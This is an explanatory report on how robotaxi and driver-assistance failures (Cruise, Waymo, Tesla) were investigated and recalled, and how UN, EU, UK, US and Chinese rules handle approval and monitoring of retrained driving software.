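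After a single mishap, this method no longer provides any confidence. Bishop and colleagues defend that result for a new vehicle, because a car meant to have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres should not have one in its first 100,000 kilometres. A large fleet will eventually have a serious accident even if its cars are acceptably safe. The method can't yet be used to determine whether that accident was bad luck or the result of a much higher accident rate, so someone has to investigate the crash.

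## Crash investigations and recalls

Investigators examine a single crash to work out what the sensors detected, what the software did and how people responded. This can show whether the software caused the crash, made it worse or played no part. Crash statistics don't make this distinction. Investigators can also find faults too rare to affect a crash rate, and tell engineers what to change.

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and correct it free of charge. This is called a recall even when the correction is a wireless update. NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation to look for a defect, and later a "recall query" to check whether the remedy was good enough. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, investigates the causes of crashes and recommends changes but can't order them.

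### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph. It then pulled towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her about 20 feet, Smart Cities Dive reports. She survived with severe injuries.

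Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) draws on that work to describe a series of failures:

1. The software did not recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian.
2. After that first impact, it lost track of her and in effect forgot her.
3. When the Cruise car hit her, the software misjudged the collision as a side impact. According to Exponent's findings in Carrier Management (2024), the car therefore continued instead of making an emergency stop.
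4. The software began to pull over without taking into account that the car had just run over someone.
5. One camera had her legs partly in view, but the software did not detect that the car was dragging her.

The first impact happened about one car length ahead. At 18.6 mph a car covers that distance in roughly 0.6 seconds, so braking after the pedestrian fell could have done little. The better chance came earlier, when a cautious driver might have slowed for someone standing in the next lane.

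Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it caused further injury. A crash rate would count one serious collision that another driver started and omit the dragging. Better pedestrian detection would have helped, and so would a simple rule that *Lessons* suggests, under which a car that has hit a person must not move until someone has checked remotely.

### What Cruise told regulators

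California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The department's stated reason, which Cruise acknowledges, was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. The lawyers found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video over a poor internet connection and had not described what it showed. They blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone.

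That last finding calls for caution because Cruise paid for the review. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and paid California's utilities commission $112,500.

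The company suffered far more from losing its permits and its reputation. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and updated the software so that a car would stay put after a crash like this one. Its recall report estimated that, without the update, a similar crash could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the "three divided by the miles" rule, Cruise would have needed at least 30 million miles without a recurrence to show on the road that the update had helped. Cruise never drove those miles, because it did not restart its driverless passenger service and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Engineers could still check in simulation that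 the car stayed put, which is fairly convincing for behaviour this simple, but the update only works if the software recognises what kind of crash has happened.

### How an update made Waymo's cars pass school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and pulls in the arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early.

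Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an unexpected interaction between an existing feature and the software release of 20 August 2025. The feature was meant to stop cars from holding up "priority vehicles", including buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road.

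This is a regression. The feature that moved the car already existed, and the engineers had changed only the predictions it used. Waymo's report doesn't specify whether that change came from retraining or from new code, but either could cause a regression like this. An engineer who tested the new predictions alone might have found them more accurate overall and still missed the problem.

| Date | Event |
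|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo dates the new release, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation after media coverage of a case in Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet |
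| 20 November | Austin's school district counts 19 violations since the start of the school year |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
| 25 March | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query into the fix |

Waymo found the first case quickly, but the faulty release stayed on at least part of the fleet for about nine weeks. NHTSA said the fleet drove roughly two million miles a week, so cars running the release covered up to 18 million miles. Waymo reported no collisions caused by the fault.

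Waymo had updated every affected car before it filed the recall. The update was already complete when Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote *School Bus Follow Up Austin* four days after Austin's count, asking Waymo whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it. The delay was longer in an earlier case. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025, covers software older than a release from the previous November. For a fleet a company owns and updates itself, a recall is often a public record of a change already made, so the filing date is a poor guide to when the danger ended.

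### Violations after the fix

Waymo said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district disagreed, and reported an average of 1.5 violations a week in its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). In one violation, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused.

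Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. But Waymo only began installing the fix that day and didn't finish until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. Those five violations show that the assurance was premature, but they are weaker evidence that the fix didn't work.

Later violations are harder to excuse. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, where the company tested two cars for four hours. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transport director as saying two or three more violations followed, and puts the district's total at 24 by mid-January. An assistant chief of the district's police said children were less safe when a Waymo passed a bus, according to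 Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The test probably gave Waymo good recordings of the buses' lights, but a car park was a poor place to reproduce the fault the company had described, which depended on how a car judged its effect on other traffic.

One likely explanation is that the August release caused only some of the violations. Waymo's recall report describes an investigation into "increased rates" of passing school buses, which suggests that its cars had sometimes done so before. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 violations in Austin alone. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026), so some may predate the August release. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully address the issue. If some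 of the behaviour predated the August release, engineers could correct the regression completely and still leave the earlier problem in place.

The violation on 12 January had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

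The car had handled the situation correctly until it requested help. Retraining could make such requests less likely, but Waymo could also improve the agents' training, what their screens show or the rule that lets one wrong answer override flashing red lights. A safety case for a driverless car therefore has to cover the people who advise it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause and has added the 25 March violation to its investigation, Talk1370 reports.

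### Judging whether the repair worked

NHTSA's recall query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency is asking whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, most of which happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

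The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so the fact that most incidents came after the fix doesn't by itself show that it failed. Suppose, for illustration, that NHTSA counted 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 21 in the roughly 35 school weeks from then until November 2026. The weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. The fleet was growing too, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. The later incidents do show that the problem continued, but without the actual counts, outsiders can't tell whether the fix made a large difference or none.

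Engineers can start by rerunning the recorded failures with the new software in a closed-loop simulator. If the car still drives off, the repair has failed. If it waits, they still need to test the software with buses and streets they did not use to develop the fix.

They also have to test for the opposite mistake, in which a car stays put when it should move. Waymo had good reason to give its cars the priority-vehicle feature, since a car that stays put can block people who need to get through. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved the car. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that this didn't significantly hinder the response. Nothing connects that event to the school-bus fix, but a careless fix could make such events more common.

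Road data can then show whether the rate has fallen. If Austin's old rate of 1.5 violations a week had continued, the chance of a clean fortnight would have been

$$e^{-1.5 \times 2} \approx 5\%$$

so two school weeks without a violation would be reasonable evidence of some improvement. To show with the same confidence that the rate had dropped to a tenth, 0.15 a week, would take 3 ÷ 0.15, or 20 school weeks without one.

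Waymo told Reuters and TechCrunch that it had received no citations since March. By early November, this period covered about 20 school weeks, just long enough to support a claim of a tenfold reduction in Austin if Waymo's statement is complete and the district kept looking for violations as carefully as before. This is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. Waymo also had time to install other updates in that time, so the November 2025 update may have contributed little to the good record. A later release could also bring the fault back, as the August release apparently made it worse.

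A better measure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each vehicle had and which software version was running in each incident. It also asked for details of relevant changes made since March 2020 or planned for the next 120 days. With those answers, an investigator could calculate a failure rate for each release, but the public can't because NHTSA has not published the figures.

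### Construction zones on freeways

In spring 2026 Waymo found another fault and took its cars off freeways until it had a fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place, including better information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

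The measures Waymo took after April would help most with closures it knew about in advance. According to Waymo, the software in May had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These two faults need different repairs.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that the final remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the recall in June. Waymo updated the cars from 16 to 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the restart in late July.

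The recall covers software releases going back to March 2022, so this fault may have existed for years before Waymo's cars encountered enough closed freeways to reveal it. Restoring the previous release would not have fixed it.

Taking the cars off freeways was a stronger remedy than an update, because a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a freeway construction zone. Waymo took a similar interim measure after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. It tightened the weather limits and updated the maps, though NHTSA still required a description of the final remedy. Restrictions like these are costly, and they depend on the car or its operators recognising the forbidden conditions. But they give engineers time to work on the software without exposing the public to the fault.

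### Tesla's recall of two million cars

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, over the steering function of Autopilot, its driver assistance system. NHTSA was concerned that the controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but issued an update with more prominent warnings, extra checks when drivers switched the function on away from highways, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

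NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. At the same time, it opened a recall query because updated cars had continued to crash and the agency's early tests of the remedy had raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

In May 2024 NHTSA said it knew of 20 crashes involving updated cars. That number can't show whether the update worked, because some of the about two million cars would crash even if the new warnings were very effective, and the count doesn't show how many would have crashed over the same distance with the old software. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for data to compare cars before and after the update.

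This repair is harder to test than Waymo's. A simulator can test whether a car waits for a bus, but not whether a bored driver will look up after a warning or get used to the warnings after a month. Tesla also released other updates that seemed related to NHTSA's concerns, so the recall remedy's effect is harder to isolate. By late 2025, NHTSA had not announced a conclusion.

### Cause, repair and candour compared

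| Case | Cause | Repair | Evidence that it worked | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise dragging | Well established, second by second | Car stays put after such a crash | No driverless passenger service afterwards to test it | Poor; Cruise later admitted submitting a false report |
| Waymo and school buses | Clear for one regression, open for later cases | Software update | Violations continued for months; no citations since March, by Waymo's account | Useful account of the cause; total counts confidential |
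| Waymo on freeways | Two possible faults named | Withdrawal, then software and operational changes | Withdrawal removed the danger; little public data since the return | Events dated and counted |
| Tesla Autopilot | Drivers paid too little attention and the controls allowed it | More warnings and checks | Crashes continued, with no published comparison of rates | Tesla disputed the defect but issued the update |

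Of these failures, the best understood one has the least evidence from the road that its repair worked. Knowing the cause of a failure helps engineers choose a fix, but it doesn't show that the fix works or that it prevents the same failure from happening in other ways. In both Waymo cases, more incidents followed the company's first response, apparently with different causes.

Waymo was more open than Cruise in its filings. Its school-bus report names the software release that caused the problem, which reveals a failure in its testing. But in Austin, an assistant chief of the school district's police told The Texas Tribune that Waymo had at first rejected the district's view that its cars endangered students. Some of what is known about the January case came from the NTSB, whose report made the remote agent's mistake public. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since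 raised concerns about how companies use remote agents.

### What investigators can't find

Investigators usually start with an event that somebody noticed. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News, which helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from there. In a city without bus cameras, the same software could pass just as many buses and draw hardly any complaints. The first known case, on 22 September, led to no crash or citation, and is on record only because Waymo's monitoring found it.

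Tesla's crash data has a similar gap. NHTSA found that the company mostly received data from crashes severe enough to trigger an airbag or seat-belt tensioner, but airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. A near miss in which the driver looks up just in time might leave no record for investigators to find.

A set of cases also doesn't give a rate. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 190 per school week. At 1.5 a week, Waymo's cars accounted for roughly 0.8% of them. The cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Nobody has published that share, so neither Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers nor the opposite claim can be checked.

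The comparison with human drivers also has a limit. The district's police say that people rarely reoffend after a ticket, whereas Waymo's cars kept reoffending. Unlike 25 tickets to different people, which are for separate lapses, 25 tickets to cars with the same software may all result from one fault. That fault is more dangerous while it lasts because every car may share it, but one successful update can correct them all.

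## Approval rules and audits of systems that change

An update can spread a new fault through a fleet as easily as a repair, so regulators have to decide which updates a company may release on its own and which someone else should check first.

Governments regulate cars in two main ways. In the EU, Japan and South Korea, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before a manufacturer can sell it, a system called type approval. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and the regulator steps in later if it finds a defect. Both systems date from a time when cars hardly changed after they left the factory.

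### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UNECE forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules come in two texts because the countries involved belong to two treaties, as Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, China and Canada. This second regulation has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that can't do so must give the forum its reasons in writing.

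Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. If they don't, it takes effect at the end of January 2027, although a member that accepts the regulation can choose not to apply it from that date. In June, UN News predicted in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the treaty's procedure takes longer.

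Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the rules' five main parts. The last column of this table shows how each part applies to a release that changes only the driving model.

| Part | What the manufacturer must do | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited procedures for safety, from development to monitoring on the road | Stands, if staff followed the procedures |
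| Credible testing | Show that its simulators, track tests and road tests give reliable results | Mostly stands, but a simulator that relies on the driving model's internal numbers needs checking |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk | Claims about how the model behaves need new evidence |
| In-service monitoring | Report serious events and safety data to the authorities | Continues, but has no data yet on the new release |
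| Data storage | Fit a recorder for safety-relevant driving data | Stands |

Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the minutes in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes sense because no short list of tests could cover everything a car might meet on open roads. But an inspector then has to judge whether the safety case is good enough, and two inspectors may disagree. The rules also leave countries some flexibility in how they apply them, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

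American carmakers found the draft vague in some places and too detailed in others. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), supported adopting it but sent NHTSA a long list of objections. The draft's simulation requirements cover even the qualifications of individual employees. It requires an independent review of the safety case but leaves open whether the reviewer may work for the manufacturer. Each country can choose whether to run its own confirmatory tests, and the draft sets no deadline for an approval decision.

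A few of the draft's requirements concern the driving itself. The car's driving "shall not cause collisions", and after a collision the car must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The second rule would have forbidden the manoeuvre in which the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The Alliance objects that in parts of the United States such an agent may take a long time to arrive. The car could block a road while it waits, but that seems a smaller problem than letting it move when it may have misjudged what it hit.

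### The competent and careful driver

Both UN texts require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is higher than the average driver's performance in crash statistics, and much harder to measure.

UNECE's draft guidance for the new rules, the *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats this driver as a general concept. It asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept and doesn't presume that any method is better than another. The UK's May 2026 proposal, also titled *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, mentions two kinds of method. One compares the car with a model of a reference driver, as Waymo does in its collision-avoidance tests. The other looks at whether the car behaves as a careful driver would.

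The choice can decide whether a car passes. Suppose the reference driver takes 1 second to react and brakes at 7.5 m/s². At 15 m/s (54 km/h) this driver needs

$$15 \times 1 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 7.5} = 15 + 15 = 30 \text{ m}$$

to stop. A child steps out from between parked vans 25 metres ahead. The reference driver would hit the child at about 31 km/h, so a car that does the same has matched the model. But a careful driver might have slowed to 12 m/s (43 km/h) on seeing the vans, and would then have stopped in 21.6 metres. By that standard the car fails, even though its reactions and brakes are just as good.

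A company has to repeat the comparison after retraining, whichever method it uses. If a new detector recognises the child 0.2 seconds later than the old one, the car needs another 3 metres to stop from 15 m/s and no longer matches even the reference driver.

The Alliance wants regulators to drop the comparison with a careful driver for now and ask only for the absence of unreasonable risk. It points out that American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, and that NHTSA has acknowledged that the data and methods for such standards don't exist yet. But someone would also have to turn "unreasonable risk" into tests and thresholds, and the comparison with a careful driver at least suggests where to start.

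### What an update triggers

UN Regulation 156, which dates from 2021, sets the rules on updates for countries in the 1958 treaty. It requires the manufacturer to have an audited system for managing software updates and to keep a record of which software version each approved function uses. Before sending out an update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If it doesn't, as with a new film menu on the passenger's screen, the manufacturer can send it out under its own procedures. If it does, the manufacturer must go to the approval authority, which can decide that the existing approval still covers the car, extend the approval, or ask for more evidence and tests.

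The manufacturer therefore makes the first decision, which is difficult for a learned model. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that an update to an AI function should not significantly modify a certified function unless certification resumes. But the manufacturer has to rely on its own tests to find out whether a retrained detector behaves significantly differently. If the tests miss the difference, the manufacturer may conclude in good faith that it doesn't need to involve the authority.

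It is safer to treat any retraining of a model that helps to drive the car as affecting an approved function, however small the measured difference. The UN discussion seems to be moving towards this view. The website GlobalAutoRegs, which summarises UN documents on vehicles, describes a paper on AI in automotive safety systems under which retraining produces a new version of the system that the company must validate, verify, assess and release under Regulation 156. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in September 2026 the UNECE working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to Regulation 156 on software identification and updates.

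### Learning in the car: a ban or a result of approval?

The working party's records show how regulators arrived at their position on online learning. In February 2021, it discussed Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). Russia suggested treating AI as ordinary software, without AI-specific design rules, and said that nobody could verify its performance. CLEPA, the European parts suppliers' association, disagreed and pointed to black-box testing and statistical methods. It also raised the problem of features that keep learning in an individual car rather than across a whole fleet, which regulators had not dealt with.

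Members returned to the subject in September 2022, when they discussed *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from FIA, the international motoring federation. OICA, the carmakers' international association, agreed with the working party that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needed approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) said that engineers would need to freeze AI software and test it first.

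In May 2023, France welcomed the same principle of validating software and then freezing it. The ITU's expert went further and advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning features, according to the minutes in CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). This advice suggests that not everyone believed such a ban already existed.

The 2026 rules can be read both ways. Sandhu and colleagues describe them under the heading "Prohibition on self-modifying AI" and tell manufacturers that they can't rely on systems that learn in real time. But in the same passage they write that the framework "assumes" automated driving software won't learn in the vehicle in a way that changes its driving, which is weaker than prohibiting it. Six months before the vote, the industry submitted CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025) to clarify the draft's statement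 on AI.

On this evidence, the restriction comes mainly from how approval works. An authority approves a particular version of the software, so a car that then changes its own driving weights is running a version that nobody has approved, whether or not the rules mention learning. For a company that wants to sell such a car in Europe, this has the same effect as a ban.

The distinction still matters for on-vehicle adaptation. If an authority approves a car that may adjust its steering offset within a tested range, the adjustment is part of the approved design, so a car that makes it is probably still the same version. A ban on all systems that learn would forbid this useful correction. The distinction also matters in the United States, where there is no approval that online learning could invalidate.

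### The European Union

Until recently, the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, let a manufacturer register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that limit first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The limit still applies to robotaxis.

The parking rules are unusually concrete. For example, the car must stop for a test object behind a curve, at the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. A company could repeat these tests in a day or two after every retraining. But the test object is the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies what that is. If retraining made the detector worse at finding small children, the company could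 in theory declare a larger object and pass the same tests. The regulation also requires the car to avoid all collisions with people in its path, so the authority should refuse such a change if it notices that the declared object is larger.

Some end-to-end driver assistance systems do things that existing rules don't allow for. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law gives them a separate route to approval by letting a national authority make an exception for new technology. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as the rules require. The first approval is provisional and applies only in that country, although other EU countries can choose to accept it. The Commission then decides whether it should apply across the Union. The exception covers the system that the authority examined, so a retrained version again raises the question of how much has changed.

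The EU's AI Act of 2024 affects cars only indirectly. Most of its duties don't apply to vehicles that need type approval, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Under one of these requirements, developers of systems that keep learning in use must reduce the risk that biased outputs become the input for later learning. A detector that trains on its own mistakes has this fault, and a future vehicle rule could address it in similar terms.

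### One retrained detector under five sets of rules

Suppose a robotaxi company discovers that its cars brake late for people carrying large objects, such as a sheet of plywood. It retrains the pedestrian detector with new examples. The sensors, the planner and the operational design domain (ODD) stay the same. This is roughly what would happen under each system:

| Rules | Outside check before release | Main check after release |
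|---|---|---|
| EU, with Regulation 156 | Yes, once the company finds that the update affects an approved function | In-service reports; the authority can withdraw approval |
| UK | Type approval, plus any conditions in the car's authorisation | Inspectors; ministers can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
| US federal law | None | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls |
| California | Usually none, if the ODD and vehicle stay the same | The state can restrict or suspend the company's permit |
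| China | The company files the update with the government, and some changes need approval | Recalls and government inspections |

In the EU, the company would give the authority its new test results and the revised parts of its safety case. The authority might accept these or ask for a track test involving pedestrians with plywood. It should also ask about pedestrians without plywood, in case the update has made the system worse at handling them.

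The UK belongs to the 1958 treaty too, but its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires a minister to authorise a vehicle as self-driving and makes a named company responsible for how it drives. The Act's safety standard, "careful and competent human drivers", is almost the same as the UN's. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information. Such a law could have changed the decisions of Cruise's staff after the dragging. Much of the detail, including how authorisation will deal with frequent updates, depends on secondary rules. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

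In the United States, the company can release the retrained detector as soon as its own reviewers approve it. But if the company concludes that the late braking is a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days, even if the update has already fixed every car. The federal government is working on voluntary guidance. In July 2026, NHTSA invited comments on topics that include safety cases, safety management and improvements after deployment, and the comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

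California also requires permits, which depend on the vehicle and on where and in what conditions it drives. A company therefore has to ask the state before extending its service by a few streets, but generally not before replacing the model its cars use everywhere to detect pedestrians.

China has been tightening its rules on updates. Since 2025, carmakers have had to file wireless updates with the authorities before sending them out, and they can't use an update to hide a defect that should lead to a recall. A mandatory national standard on software updates, which resembles Regulation 156, has applied to new types of car since January 2026. China has also published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to the minutes in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), China's representative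 told the working party that the country's rules build on the global text but are more detailed.

### Approving changes in advance

If every retraining needs a new decision from an authority, a company that updates its cars every six weeks will need eight or nine decisions a year. The authority could instead approve a plan for future changes together with the first release. The company could then make any change within the plan without asking again.

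Under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment, if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts similar plans for medical devices that use AI. However, Article 43 is not among the requirements that the Commission must take into account for cars, so it is only a model for vehicle rules so far.

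In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed at the UN that manufacturers have an audited "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the aim as avoiding both special test procedures for AI and the re-approval of model updates. This would save a lot of work, but evidence about procedures doesn't show how a particular release drives. The published parts of Wayve's safety case have the same weakness.

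A plan for the pedestrian detector could combine the two approaches. It might allow the company to retrain the detector on new images, but not to change the sensors, the ODD or the runtime monitor. Each new version would have to do at least as well as the old one for every important group, such as children and pedestrians at night, on test images that the developers had never used. The company would first install the new version in a small part of the fleet, and go back to the previous release if emergency stops became more common. The authority would receive the results for each version and could object.

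The thresholds in such a plan need care because small losses can add up. Suppose it allows each release to miss up to 2% more pedestrians than the one before, to allow for random variation in the tests. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the detector misses

$$1.02^{10} \approx 1.22$$

times as many pedestrians as the one the authority approved, an increase of 22%, although every update complied with the plan. Comparing each release with the first approved version as well as the previous one would prevent this.

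A plan could in principle cover online learning too, but the car would have to run a large set of tests on itself before using each new version. Somebody would also have to show that those tests catch dangerous changes, which nobody has done for a car on public roads.

### Reports after release

After approving a release or a plan, an authority still needs to find out how the cars perform. Under the UN rules, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, send a follow-up within 30 days where the rules require one, and provide safety data every year. According to Sandhu and colleagues, companies must report events including collisions, driving outside the ODD, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. The cars must also support remote termination, which switches off automated driving and keeps it off until someone restores authorisation. This could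 stop a faulty release much faster than an update could replace it.

The annual data will arrive too late to affect most updates. If a release lasts six weeks, the company may have issued several more before the authority sees a yearly total that includes it. The prompt reports are more useful for finding a regression, particularly if each one identifies the software version, which NHTSA asked Waymo to do in its school-bus investigation. If the authority also had the mileage for each version, it could compare their incident rates.

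The Alliance thinks the draft's definition of a serious event is too broad. An injury counts if it needs "medical attention", which the Alliance says could include someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage. A crash also counts if a truck tows the car away, but a car with a broken sensor may need towing after a minor bump. These are fair points about workload, but minor events help an inspector compare two releases because there are enough of them to show a change within weeks.

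Near misses could provide even earlier warnings. GlobalAutoRegs summarises research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers tested how well simple measurements separate crashes from normal driving. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because crashes are so rare, most alarms based on this distance would still be false, so it is better suited to comparing whole releases than to judging single events.

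### Expertise and access

Critics of approval doubt that inspectors can assess learned software at all. The Alliance told NHTSA that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to examine safety cases as deeply as the draft requires. It represents companies that would rather not wait for such an examination, but governments have said much the same. The UK and Germany stated in *AI* (2025), a proposal for a UN group on the subject, that approval authorities and the testing firms they use lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. A year later, Sweden's representative said someone still needed to clarify how authorities should assess AI.

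The rules also have gaps. In September 2026, the UK identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no provisions for assessing them, and assessment provisions that match no requirement, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Japan has asked the group to consider end-to-end systems separately, because their decisions are hard to trace, their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. UNECE's main guidance document should help inspectors apply the rules, but it will be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That is about two months after Regulation 185 could take effect. Final drafts of the next amendments aren't due until January 2029, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

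Mutual recognition makes weak inspection in one country a problem for others. In answer to a question from Switzerland, the UK's representative said that the rules on authorities' competence apply only to the authority that grants an approval, not to countries that merely receive approved cars. One capable authority could therefore serve dozens of countries efficiently. But manufacturers can choose where to apply, and have a reason to prefer an authority that asks few questions about updates.

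Inspectors also need access to the evidence, but the Alliance wants limits on that access. It fears that competitors could learn a company's methods through reviewers who work on several safety cases, and that lawyers could use internal safety analyses against the company in court. It asks that companies disclose only what an assessment needs.

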